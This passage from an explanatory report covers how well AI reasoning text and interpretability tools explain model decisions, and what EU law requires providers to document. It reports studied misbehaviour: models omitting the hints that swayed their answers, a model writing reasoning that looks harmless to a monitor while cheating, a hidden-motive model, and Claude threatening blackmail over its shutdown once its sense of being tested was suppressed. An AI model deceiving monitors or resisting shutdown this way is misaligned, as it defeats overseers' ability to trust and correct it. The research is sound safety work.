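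Young then repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions. Over 41,832 runs, the five types of hint that consisted of added text changed the answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning text as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little relation to model size.

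The type of hint made a large difference, and so did the method of judging. Besides the Claude judge, Young used a combined method that searched each text for set phrases and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three other language models:

| What the hint told the model | Disclosure rate, Claude judge | Disclosure rate, combined method |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
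| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question's data gave this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The figures for the professor differ so much because a text can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. A model might write that a professor favours C, work through the problem and arrive at C. A search for phrases counts this as disclosure, while a strict judge may not, because the text doesn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) reports 883 cases with the professor hint that only the combined method counted as disclosure, and two that only the Claude judge counted. The ranking of the 12 models also depended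 on the method, with Qwen3.5-27B first under the combined method (98.9%) and seventh under the Claude judge (68.3%).

A single disclosure rate advertised by a provider therefore depends partly on how it was measured. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in 2025 and 74.8% in *Lie to Me*, but *Lie to Me* used more explicit hints, a possibly updated version of the model and a broader standard for acknowledgement.

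These rates may not carry over to customer service. All the questions were multiple-choice, and the hints pointed to wrong answers. In the refund case, the chatbot is instructed to answer from the policy page, so its reasoning text would probably cite the page. An influence that should not affect the decision, such as the customer's name, is more like a planted hint. If the name made the model less likely to grant a refund, its reasoning text might never mention the name.

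### What reaches the visible answer

A customer normally sees the answer and not the raw reasoning text. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, used the same runs to compare the two. In 10,506 cases in which a model had chosen the option in the hint, Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint:

| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text and answer | 32.4% |
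| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would have seen no mention of the hint in about two thirds of the cases. The share of cases in which only the reasoning text mentioned it ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. None of the 819 answers from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose reasoning text had the highest disclosure rate in *Lie to Me*, mentioned the hint only in that text in 92.5% of cases. An engineer who reads a model's reasoning text can therefore learn about influences that a customer who sees only the answers would rarely find mentioned.

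Young describes this gap as suppression, but much of it may be due to the prompt, which asked the models to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons, so a short answer had little room for any. The word search was also crude, since for the hint about an earlier conversation it counted the word "consistent", which a model might use about anything. The figures show what a reader of the answers would miss, but they don't show that the models suppressed it.

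Many consumer chatbots show a short summary of the reasoning text, and many company help chats show only the reply. The company itself often gets at most a summary. A summary is also generated text, and it can omit a cause that appears in the reasoning. The experiments on open models used the raw reasoning text, so their disclosure rates do not apply to summaries.

### Changing the reasoning text

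Hint experiments test whether one known cause appears in the reasoning text. Other experiments change the text to test whether it affects the answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cuts the text short, inserts a mistake, rewords it or replaces it with dots. The paper's example is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5, which is 120. If the text wrongly gives the product as 100, a model that then answers 100 has used the text, while one that still answers 120 has not relied on that step.

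*Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* reports that the changes to the reasoning text affected answers most on logic problems and least on questions of factual knowledge, where the text looked more like a rationalisation. On most tasks, larger models also depended less on their reasoning text than smaller ones did.

Models' ability may explain part of this pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) adjusted one of these measures for models' tendency to favour certain answer options, and found that the better a model was at a task, the less faithful its text appeared. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning will give the same answer when someone alters that reasoning. The written argument may still be sound, even though the model did not need it to reach the answer.

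Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, extended such tests to 16 models, including commercial ones. They removed one sentence of the written reasoning at a time and counted how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model one sentence by itself and counted how often it reached the same answer, which they call sufficiency. Their overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency), so it is high when each sentence matters and none is enough alone. These are some of their results for judging whether a film review is positive or negative, and for school maths problems:

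| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Grok-4, reasoning mode | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

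Basu and Chakraborty distinguish three patterns. In "genuine reasoning", writing out steps improves accuracy and the individual steps matter. In "scaffolding", the steps improve accuracy but no single step matters. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of the maths problems with written steps and 2% without, yet removing any one step rarely changed its answer. In "decoration", the steps neither improve accuracy nor matter individually, as with GPT-5.4 on film reviews.

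A low necessity score does not prove that the reasoning text had no effect. Removing one sentence may not change the answer if another sentence supports it, just as removing one policy page may not change the answer if another page also contains the 14-day limit. For example, a review that calls a film dull, slow and badly acted gives a model three sufficient reasons to call it negative, and the model's reasoning text may use all three.

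Very high scores also need careful interpretation. With only two possible answers, a model that guessed from a single sentence should match its original answer about half the time. o4-mini matched only 1.6% of the time, which suggests that it often gave neither answer when most of the text was missing. Basu and Chakraborty attribute the high scores to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results. But because xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and Basu and Chakraborty classified that model by its behaviour, it is not independent evidence for their explanation.

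When asked to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote more steps, but necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A deployer that adds "explain your reasoning carefully" to its system prompt may therefore get a longer explanation that has no more to do with the answer.

### Easy and difficult questions

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether models depend more on their reasoning text when a task is hard for them. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, inserted an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer.

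Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, followed the error more often on subjects where it was normally less accurate. It did so 3.9% of the time on school maths, where it normally got 86.5% of questions right, 22.3% on general knowledge (74.8% right) and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning problems (57.9% right). But the type of error differed as well as the difficulty, because the maths errors were wrong numbers or operations and the others were false statements. Jia and Mu therefore inserted false statements into the school maths problems and numerical errors into harder arithmetic. Difficulty mattered more than the type of error, as the model followed 6.5% of the false statements and 64.5% of the numerical errors.

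A second small model showed the same pattern, and a third, trained on the outputs of a reasoning model, followed fewer errors overall. The experiment included no large commercial models.

Comparing 20 days with a limit of 14 is easy for a current model. If Jia and Mu's result holds for larger models, the chatbot in the refund case could reach its refusal directly from the page, with little influence from its reasoning text. Reasoning text would probably matter more if a model had to weigh a customer's income, debts and payment history under a long lending policy. The text would then be better evidence of what went wrong, but a mistake in it would also be more likely to cause a wrong decision.

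### Telling which steps mattered

An engineer who reads a long reasoning text has to decide which lines affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this by repetition. They stopped the text at a given step, had the model finish it 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same with the next step included. The importance of a step is the difference between the two results:

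A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far, a is the next step, V(s) is the chance of reaching the original answer from s, and Q(s, a) is that chance after a is added. A step counted as consequential if it very probably changed the chance by more than ten percentage points.

In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, once about the set-up of the problem and once about the coordinates of a point. The remark about the coordinates raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. The remark about the set-up had no effect, though the two look equally important.

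Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best result the data allowed. A model trained for this task did much better on texts that ended in a wrong answer, but remained poor when the answer was right. Small models wrote the texts while solving maths problems, and the study did not test human readers, who might do better or worse.

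Consequential steps were fairly rare. With a small Qwen model in reasoning mode, 61% of responses were more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards, compared with 24% with it off. In many cases the model had largely solved the problem before writing much.

Repeated completion would also work for the refund chatbot if the company ran an open model and had kept the reasoning text. Suppose the text contains the line "No exceptions are allowed." Engineers could have the model finish the text many times from just before that line and many times from just after it. If the model refused in 88% of the runs started before the line and 90% of those started after it, quoting the line to the customer as the reason would be misleading.

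### Whether an incomplete account is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint experiments understate how faithful reasoning text is, because they count an incomplete account as an unfaithful one. Any short text must leave out most of a computation that involves billions of numbers. If it omits the hint, the steps it does include may still have led to the answer.

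One study first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning text failed to mention a hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. In another test of the same texts, replacing the text with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. In those cases, the text had affected the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

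They also separated the hint's influence into two parts:

direct effect = p(x′, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c′) − p(x, c)

Here p is the probability of the hinted answer, x is the question without the hint, and x′ is the question with it. The model writes reasoning text c for x and c′ for x′. The direct effect is the change in p when the hint is added but the reasoning text stays c. The indirect effect is the change in p when c′ replaces c but the hint is left out.

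The same calculation works for the old policy page, here with invented numbers. Suppose that, with the page in the input, the model writes only "She is outside the refund period, so refuse" as its reasoning text. Without the page, it writes a different text, and the chance of refusal is 0.20. Adding the page but keeping this second text raises the chance to 0.45, a direct effect of 0.25. Leaving the page out but using the sentence about the refund period raises it from 0.20 to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.40. The sentence is therefore a cause of the refusal, even though it doesn't mention the page that led the model to write it.

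Zaman and Srivastava found that the professor hint had an indirect effect for all three models on every task, even though the texts never mentioned the professor. The hint also had a direct effect, often of similar size, so the texts carried only part of its influence.

In another of their tests, Gemma-3-4B wrote 16 reasoning texts for the same question, and the probability that at least one mentioned the professor was close to 90%. For the other two small models it stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped when the hint was in data tags or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with more attempts as a sign that the texts were incomplete rather than false. But one mention in 16 texts is little help to a customer who receives only one. Their automatic judge was also weak, since only 36% of the texts it counted as mentioning the hint actually did. They repeated two tests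 on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.

The disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues require a faithful account to include every critical cause, while Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness as a separate quality. Both papers conclude that reasoning text is useful but needs checking by other methods.

The distinction may make little difference to a company that owes someone an explanation. Under American credit law, a lender may not leave out a principal reason, and the CJEU requires an account of the procedure actually applied. An explanation that omitted the fact that decided the case could fail either standard, even if every sentence in it were true.

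METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, defends reasoning text for a different purpose in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its experiments suggest that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor their models. METR compares the text to a scratchpad. On tasks that need planning or memory, a model has to write down what it is doing, so the text tends to be informative. This fits Jia and Mu's finding about difficult questions.

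Reasoning text must be more complete to explain one decision than to monitor many. A bank that scans the reasoning text of a million conversations for signs of discrimination needs only a few examples to start an investigation, so the scan is useful even if only some of the affected texts contain those signs. But to explain a refusal to a customer from the reasoning text, the bank needs the text of her own conversation to include the cause.

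Barez and colleagues also answer the objection that people rationalise their decisions too, as Norton and colleagues' participants did. They argue that a person's account in an important matter can be checked against documents and other evidence, while users often accept reasoning text without any such check. Of the 1,000 research papers they surveyed that used reasoning text, 21.7% treated it as a true account of the model's computation.

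Training can make reasoning text less informative. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which developers rewarded a model for reasoning text that looked harmless to a monitor. The model learned to write such text while it kept cheating at its tasks. A provider that trained its models to produce reassuring reasoning for customers would risk the same result.

### What the internet company can tell its customer

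Suppose the internet company's engineers obtain a summary of the reasoning behind the refused €60 refund. It says that the policy page allows 14 days, that the customer cancelled after 20 and that the instructions allow no exceptions. The summary tells them where to look. They can then check the company's records to confirm that the old page was in the input, and run the request again without it. In the earlier invented results, most runs then ended in a refund. The company can now write:

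> Our chatbot refused you a refund after reading an outdated policy page. When we repeated your request without that page, it usually granted the refund. Under our current policy you are entitled to €60, which we have paid.

None of these sentences relies on the summary. If the company had only the summary, it could truthfully write only that the system produced a text mentioning a 14-day limit before it refused. That would not establish what caused the refusal.

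The company should not infer anything from what the summary leaves out. If the customer suspects that her foreign name played a part, the statement "our records of the system's reasoning do not mention your name" would be true but should hardly reassure her. Even the model with the highest disclosure rate in *Lie to Me* omitted about one in ten of the hints that had changed its answer. She needs a comparison of refusal rates under different names.

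The same caution applies to the chatbot's replies. When a customer asks why it refused, the company can have it state the rule it was given, name the page where the rule appears and offer a review by staff. The customer can check that rule against the published terms, which she can't do with a claim such as "I carefully considered your circumstances."

A company can also design the chatbot so that part of the text it writes determines its answer. Young describes a method in which a model translates a question into program code, which then computes the answer. The refund chatbot could similarly fill in a short form with the number of days since the order and the limit on the policy page, and ordinary code would compare the two. If the model enters 20 and 14, those numbers are the reason for the refusal, whatever else the model writes. The form would not explain why the model entered 14, but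 the engineers could check that number against the policy page in the model's input, and check that page against the current policy.

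## Tracing the computation inside the model

Running the refund request again without the old policy page shows that the page mattered, but not how the model got from "14 days" to "cannot". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the internal computations that produce an output. They study the model's hidden states, also called activations, which are numbers that, unlike the parameters, change with every input.

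### From neurons to features

Much of a language model consists of neurons, small units that each produce one activation. A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, so an engineer can't easily tell from its activation which concept the model is using, as they could if one neuron responded only to refunds and another only to dates. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

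Researchers try to undo this mixing by training a second network. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built one that reproduces the output of a model's neurons from a much larger set of units called features. Its training minimises:

Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λS

Here y is the output of the neurons in one layer, ŷ is the second network's approximation of it, and the sum runs over the layers. S is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Because of the penalty, the network uses only a few features at a time, and many of these match concepts that people recognise. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

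Researchers label a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. If these are mostly about Texas, they call it a "Texas" feature. The labels are human judgements, and Ameisen and colleagues think they are usually much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

### Building and testing an attribution graph

Putting the features in place of the neurons gives a replacement model, which researchers can study more easily than the original. For one particular input, they copy the original's attention weights and add a correction wherever the two models' activations differ. The influence of one feature on another is then a simple product:

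A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

Here a(s) is how active feature s is, and w(s→t) is the strength of its connection to feature t. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.3 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 to the "Austin" feature's total input, which is the sum of all such contributions.

An attribution graph is a diagram of these influences, from the input words to one output token. Unlike an attribution score for part of the input, it includes the steps in between. Even a short input can produce millions of connections, so software removes the least important ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then manually group features with similar meanings.

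Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". A direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" contributes alongside this two-step route.

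The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers changed activations in the original model. They suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features that they had found using a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is like removing the policy page from the chatbot's input, except that it changes an intermediate step that appears nowhere in the text.

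### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 contains two main parallel paths. One approximates the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get something near 92. The other handles only the last digit, combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". Together, the two results give 95.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The graph for this longer conversation showed the same features as before. They trace the mismatch between the model's explanation and its computation to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to add because training adjusted its parameters to make correct predictions more likely, whatever computation produced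 them.

The schoolbook explanation justifies the answer 95, just as the missing receipt justified the clerk's refusal. But it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model might fail. If the approximate path were off by ten, the model could get the last digit right and the tens digit wrong, even when there was nothing to carry.

The model also uses the last-digit path in texts that contain no visible sum. In one academic citation, it had to predict the publication year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

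### What the graphs leave out

These examples are successes, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stress that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues found that the features for Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to reproduce 21.7% of the neurons' output, by a standard measure of error. When they replaced all the neurons in a smaller test model with features and made no corrections, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in only 50% of cases, on a test that left out easy predictions. They also scored how much of a graph's influence came from features rather than unexplained corrections. A representative graph for the small model scored 0.80 out of 1 on a measure that gives partial credit, and 0.61 on a stricter one.

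A more serious gap for a company chatbot is that the graphs show what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model's attention selected it. For example, when a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not that the model matched the second "Aunt" with the first. A graph of the refund reply might show that the "14" on the policy page led to the "14" in the refusal, without showing why the model relied on that line rather than another.

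A graph can also miss a cause because it shows only active features. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, this suppression can lead it to make up an answer. Explaining that answer requires finding out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but they don't appear in the graph unless someone adds them.

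The work is also slow. When the method succeeds, a trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture, and longer to test it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that even prompts of tens of words take a few hours. The refund chatbot's input is much longer, and each graph explains just one token of the reply. At two hours per graph, analyzing one graph for each of 1,000 refused customers would take one person about a year of full-time work.

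Most deployers could not use the method, because it requires the model's parameters and they, like the internet company, only rent their model. A deployer that runs a popular open model can produce attribution graphs with the free software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), but those graphs would not show what happened inside a rented model. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe how researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have since joined Anthropic in replicating and extending the method.

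### Putting activations into words

Some newer methods turn activations directly into words. This saves the work of reading a graph, but the words may be as unfaithful as a chatbot's account of itself, so researchers need a way to check them against the model.

One approach is to train a model on explanations produced by other methods. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to describe what their features represent, how their activations affect one another and which input tokens influenced an output. Tens of thousands of examples were enough for the models to explain some new cases correctly. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable. This suggests that a model can use information about its own computation that other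 models lack. However, Li and colleagues checked the explanations against results from existing interpretability methods, so any errors in those methods could carry over.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. They train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They score the result as follows:

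share explained = 1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the activations)

The systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

A good score does not prove that a description is true, because nothing in the scoring requires the text to have any meaningful connection with the activation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The two copies could in principle communicate in a private code. The researchers therefore also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its activations indicated that the next line would end in "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made related edits, converted the new text back into an activation, and used the difference to alter the model's computation. This changed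 the rhyme as intended about half the time.

The descriptions sometimes include invented details, such as phrases that never appeared in the input. But they can still point to a cause that nobody would find in the conversation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, which confirmed the explanation. The examples paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language.

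A cheaper method, the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of single words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines it by the average effect of a small change:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h

Here h stands for the activations at one layer and h(final) for those at the last layer, which the model uses to compute its scores for the next token. Averaging over 1,000 texts shows which words an activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Claude had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", which appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

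The lens reveals much less about routine processing. When the researchers removed the patterns it detects, Claude could hardly do multi-step reasoning, but it still extracted facts from passages about as well as before. The lens may therefore show little when a chatbot reads "14 days" off a policy page.

Anthropic has also tested whether a model can report on its activations by itself. In one experiment, researchers told Claude that they might have inserted a concept into its activations and asked what it noticed. They had inserted "lightning", and Claude reported lightning. Anthropic says this also worked for many other concepts, while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite earlier tests by Lindsey in which models could sometimes do this. As in the hint experiments, the researchers knew the correct answer because they had planted the concept. In another test, Claude silently chose a sport,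 and the lens showed "soccer". After the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude named rugby. These tests show that some self-reports depend on the activations they describe, but not that a model can report why it refused a refund. Claude 3.5 Haiku could not report how it had added two numbers.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) describes VERITAS, a method that uses the Jacobian lens to judge whether a model's reasoning text is faithful. The method starts with questions that have both a faithful and an unfaithful reasoning text. It compares the activations behind the two texts and uses the lens to find words that distinguish them. For faithful texts, these words tend to stay connected to the task, and words about checking become more common later on. For unfaithful texts, words about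 explaining and reporting dominate. A simple statistical classifier then looks for these patterns in new texts.

Wang and colleagues checked VERITAS's classifications against the labels in five datasets. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful texts. Random guessing would score 0.5. VERITAS averaged 0.749 with Qwen3 and 0.737 with Llama 3.1, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best competing methods. This is a clear improvement, but VERITAS is still not accurate enough to settle a complaint. If 100 of 1,000 reasoning texts were unfaithful and the classifier were right 75% of the time about both kinds, it would flag 75 unfaithful texts and 225 faithful ones, so three out of four flags would be wrong.

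### What a regulator could test today

No one can give a complete account of how a model produced a reply. Even after software has simplified it, an attribution graph often contains hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a description of every step would not be a sufficient explanation either.

Testing whether one suspected factor affected one behaviour is more practical than explaining a model's whole reply. Anthropic ran such a test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was acting as an email assistant in an invented company. The model could read in the emails that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while it was reading the emails. The researchers suspected that the model behaved well partly because it had detected a test. When they switched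 off the patterns for such words and ran the scenario again, the model threatened blackmail in some runs.

A regulator could use the same design to investigate discrimination. Suppose it suspects that a lender's language model refuses women more often than men with similar finances. It could begin by changing the names on applications, which requires no access to the model's parameters. But a model may also infer gender from a job history or a style of writing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implies them. With the provider's help, the regulator could:

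1. Find the activation pattern for the applicant's inferred gender.
2. Suppress the pattern and run the same applications many times.
3. Suppress unrelated patterns of similar strength, to see how much any disturbance changes the results.
4. Compare the refusal rates.

Suppose the model normally refuses 60% of the women's applications, but refuses 45% with the gender pattern suppressed and still about 60% with unrelated patterns suppressed. This would be good evidence that the model uses gender, though the regulator would have to check that the pattern did not also encode other information, such as occupation. Finding the pattern alone would not show this, because a model can encode information that it never uses in a decision.

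The regulator would also need control over how the provider runs the test. Ameisen and colleagues typically try an intervention at several layers and use the one with the largest effect. That is reasonable in exploratory research, but a provider that wanted to hide a result could choose the layer with the smallest effect. Lindsey and colleagues label and group their features before they measure the results of an intervention. A regulator could likewise require the provider to choose the layer, the strength of the intervention and the applications before measuring any results.

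The main objection to using these methods for compliance is that they miss too much. Lindsey and colleagues warn against exaggerating the methods' readiness for safety audits, because of the "very significant likelihood" of overlooking an important computation. *Verbalizable Representations* does not claim that monitoring with the Jacobian lens is sufficient, partly because a well-practised harmful behaviour might bypass the patterns the lens detects. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe the interpretability of language models as still in its early stages.

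Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence that written descriptions of a model's activations can help uncover a hidden motive, but not reliably. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden motive, which showed up in odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated auditor identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the descriptions, compared with less than 3% when it had only other tools.

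A failed search is therefore only weak evidence that a model is fair. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a lender's model is biased, and its audit would detect that bias 15% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of bias falls only to about 17.5%. A provider should not be able to present that result as proof of compliance. If the audit finds a suspected factor and suppressing it changes the model's refusals, the regulator has a strong reason to demand the lender's decision records and look for the people affected.

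## What documents about the model can tell a customer or regulator

Tracing a model's computation takes a trained researcher hours for a single token, and most deployers cannot do it. Documents about the model are much easier to get. Providers publish some, and EU law requires others. Providers usually write them before a deployer's customers start using the model, so they cannot show why the €60 refund was refused. They are evidence of how the model behaves in general, such as how often it failed its developers' tests.

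### From model cards to system cards

In 2019, the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with each trained model. It would state what the model was for, what data its developers had used and how well it performed. The card would also give separate error rates for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a high error rate in a small group. For example, they reported errors by age and gender for a model that detected smiles in photographs.

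A page or two can document a smile detector, which has one task, but people use a language model for thousands of tasks, and nobody could list an error rate for each. Providers of large language models now publish longer reports, usually called system cards, that focus on safety. A typical system card reports how often the model complied with harmful requests and refused harmless ones, and whether it could help someone attack computers or make weapons.

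The rate at which a model refuses harmless requests measures excessive caution, such as declining to explain how to kill weeds because the question contains the word "kill". A provider's general tests, including this one, cannot measure how often the internet company's chatbot withholds refunds that the company's policy allows, because that depends on the company's own policy pages, system prompt and search software.

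### What model providers must write down in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include the models behind most new chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the text as it stood in July 2026. Besides adopting a copyright policy, these providers must produce three documents:

- technical documentation for the authorities, available on request, which covers the model's training, its testing and the results of its evaluation
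- information for companies that build systems on the model, so that they understand what it can and cannot do
- a public summary of the content used to train the model

The authorities are the European Commission's AI Office and the national bodies that enforce the Act. The internet company is entitled to the second document because it built its chatbot on a rented model. A company that uses a free, open-source model may not get this document, because the Act exempts providers of such models from the first two duties unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, the AI Office can enforce these rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones.

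Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the first document, and the European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists those of the second. Under Annex XII, a provider must tell companies that build on its model, among other things, what tasks the model is for, how large it is, how much text it accepts and what kinds of data it was trained on. The list does not include test results or error rates.

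A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can meet these duties. Providers that do not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Oliver and Bommasani (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, present the chapter on transparency, which comes with a form for providers to fill in. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks who may receive each piece of information. Providers should give companies that build on the model their part without waiting for a request, while the authorities have to ask. These are some of the fields:

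| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, release date and general architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended uses and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types and origins of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | Exact figure | Range | Range |
| Tools and software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |
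| Main steps of training, and reasons for key choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measures to detect bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of computation used for training | Yes | Order of magnitude | No |

The public summary of training content may have to include some of this information in shortened form, such as the types and origins of the data. The code only encourages providers to consider publishing the rest.

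### What the form leaves out

The form calls for short, general answers, with recommended lengths of 20 words for the model's architecture, 200 for its intended uses and 400 for the training process. An engineer at the internet company could use it to check whether the provider intended the model for customer support, but not how often the model ignores a system prompt or repeats an outdated page, because the form has no field for test results. Article 53 includes evaluation results in the documentation for authorities, but Annex XI requires them in detail only for models with systemic risk, which a different chapter of the code covers.

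The engineer can ask the provider for more information. Providers that sign the code promise to answer such requests within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, if a company needs the information to understand the model's capabilities and limits or to comply with the AI Act. She could argue that she needs to know how well the model follows instructions before she lets it handle refunds. Annex XII sets only a minimum, which supports her argument. The provider could reply that its test results are trade secrets, which the code protects.

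Neither Article 53 nor the code gives the customer a right to ask. The internet company may also be barred from passing on what it learns, because the Act requires recipients to keep the information confidential. A national authority must make its request through the AI Office, state the legal basis and ask only for what it strictly needs for its tasks under the AI Act. An authority investigating wrongly refused refunds under consumer law could not use this route.

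The code could help in a dispute years later. Providers must update the documentation when a model changes and keep earlier versions for ten years after they put the model on the market. An investigator could then check what the provider had told the internet company at the time. The code does not require the provider to keep the old model running.

### Documents for high-risk systems

The AI Act requires much more for high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, but these duties apply only from December 2027. The provider must write technical documentation that lets authorities check whether the system complies with the Act. Article 13 also requires instructions for use, which the deployer receives with the system. They must state:

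- the system's intended purpose
- its level of accuracy and how the provider measured it
- known circumstances in which it may cause harm
- where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people
- how humans should oversee it and, where applicable, how the deployer can interpret its output

These instructions for high-risk systems resemble the original model card, and both are possible because the systems they describe have a defined purpose. A credit agency can measure how often people with a score of 540 fail to repay. The internet company could then use those figures to defend or reconsider its minimum score of 600. The company would still need the customer's own data to explain why she scored 540.

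### How much providers disclose

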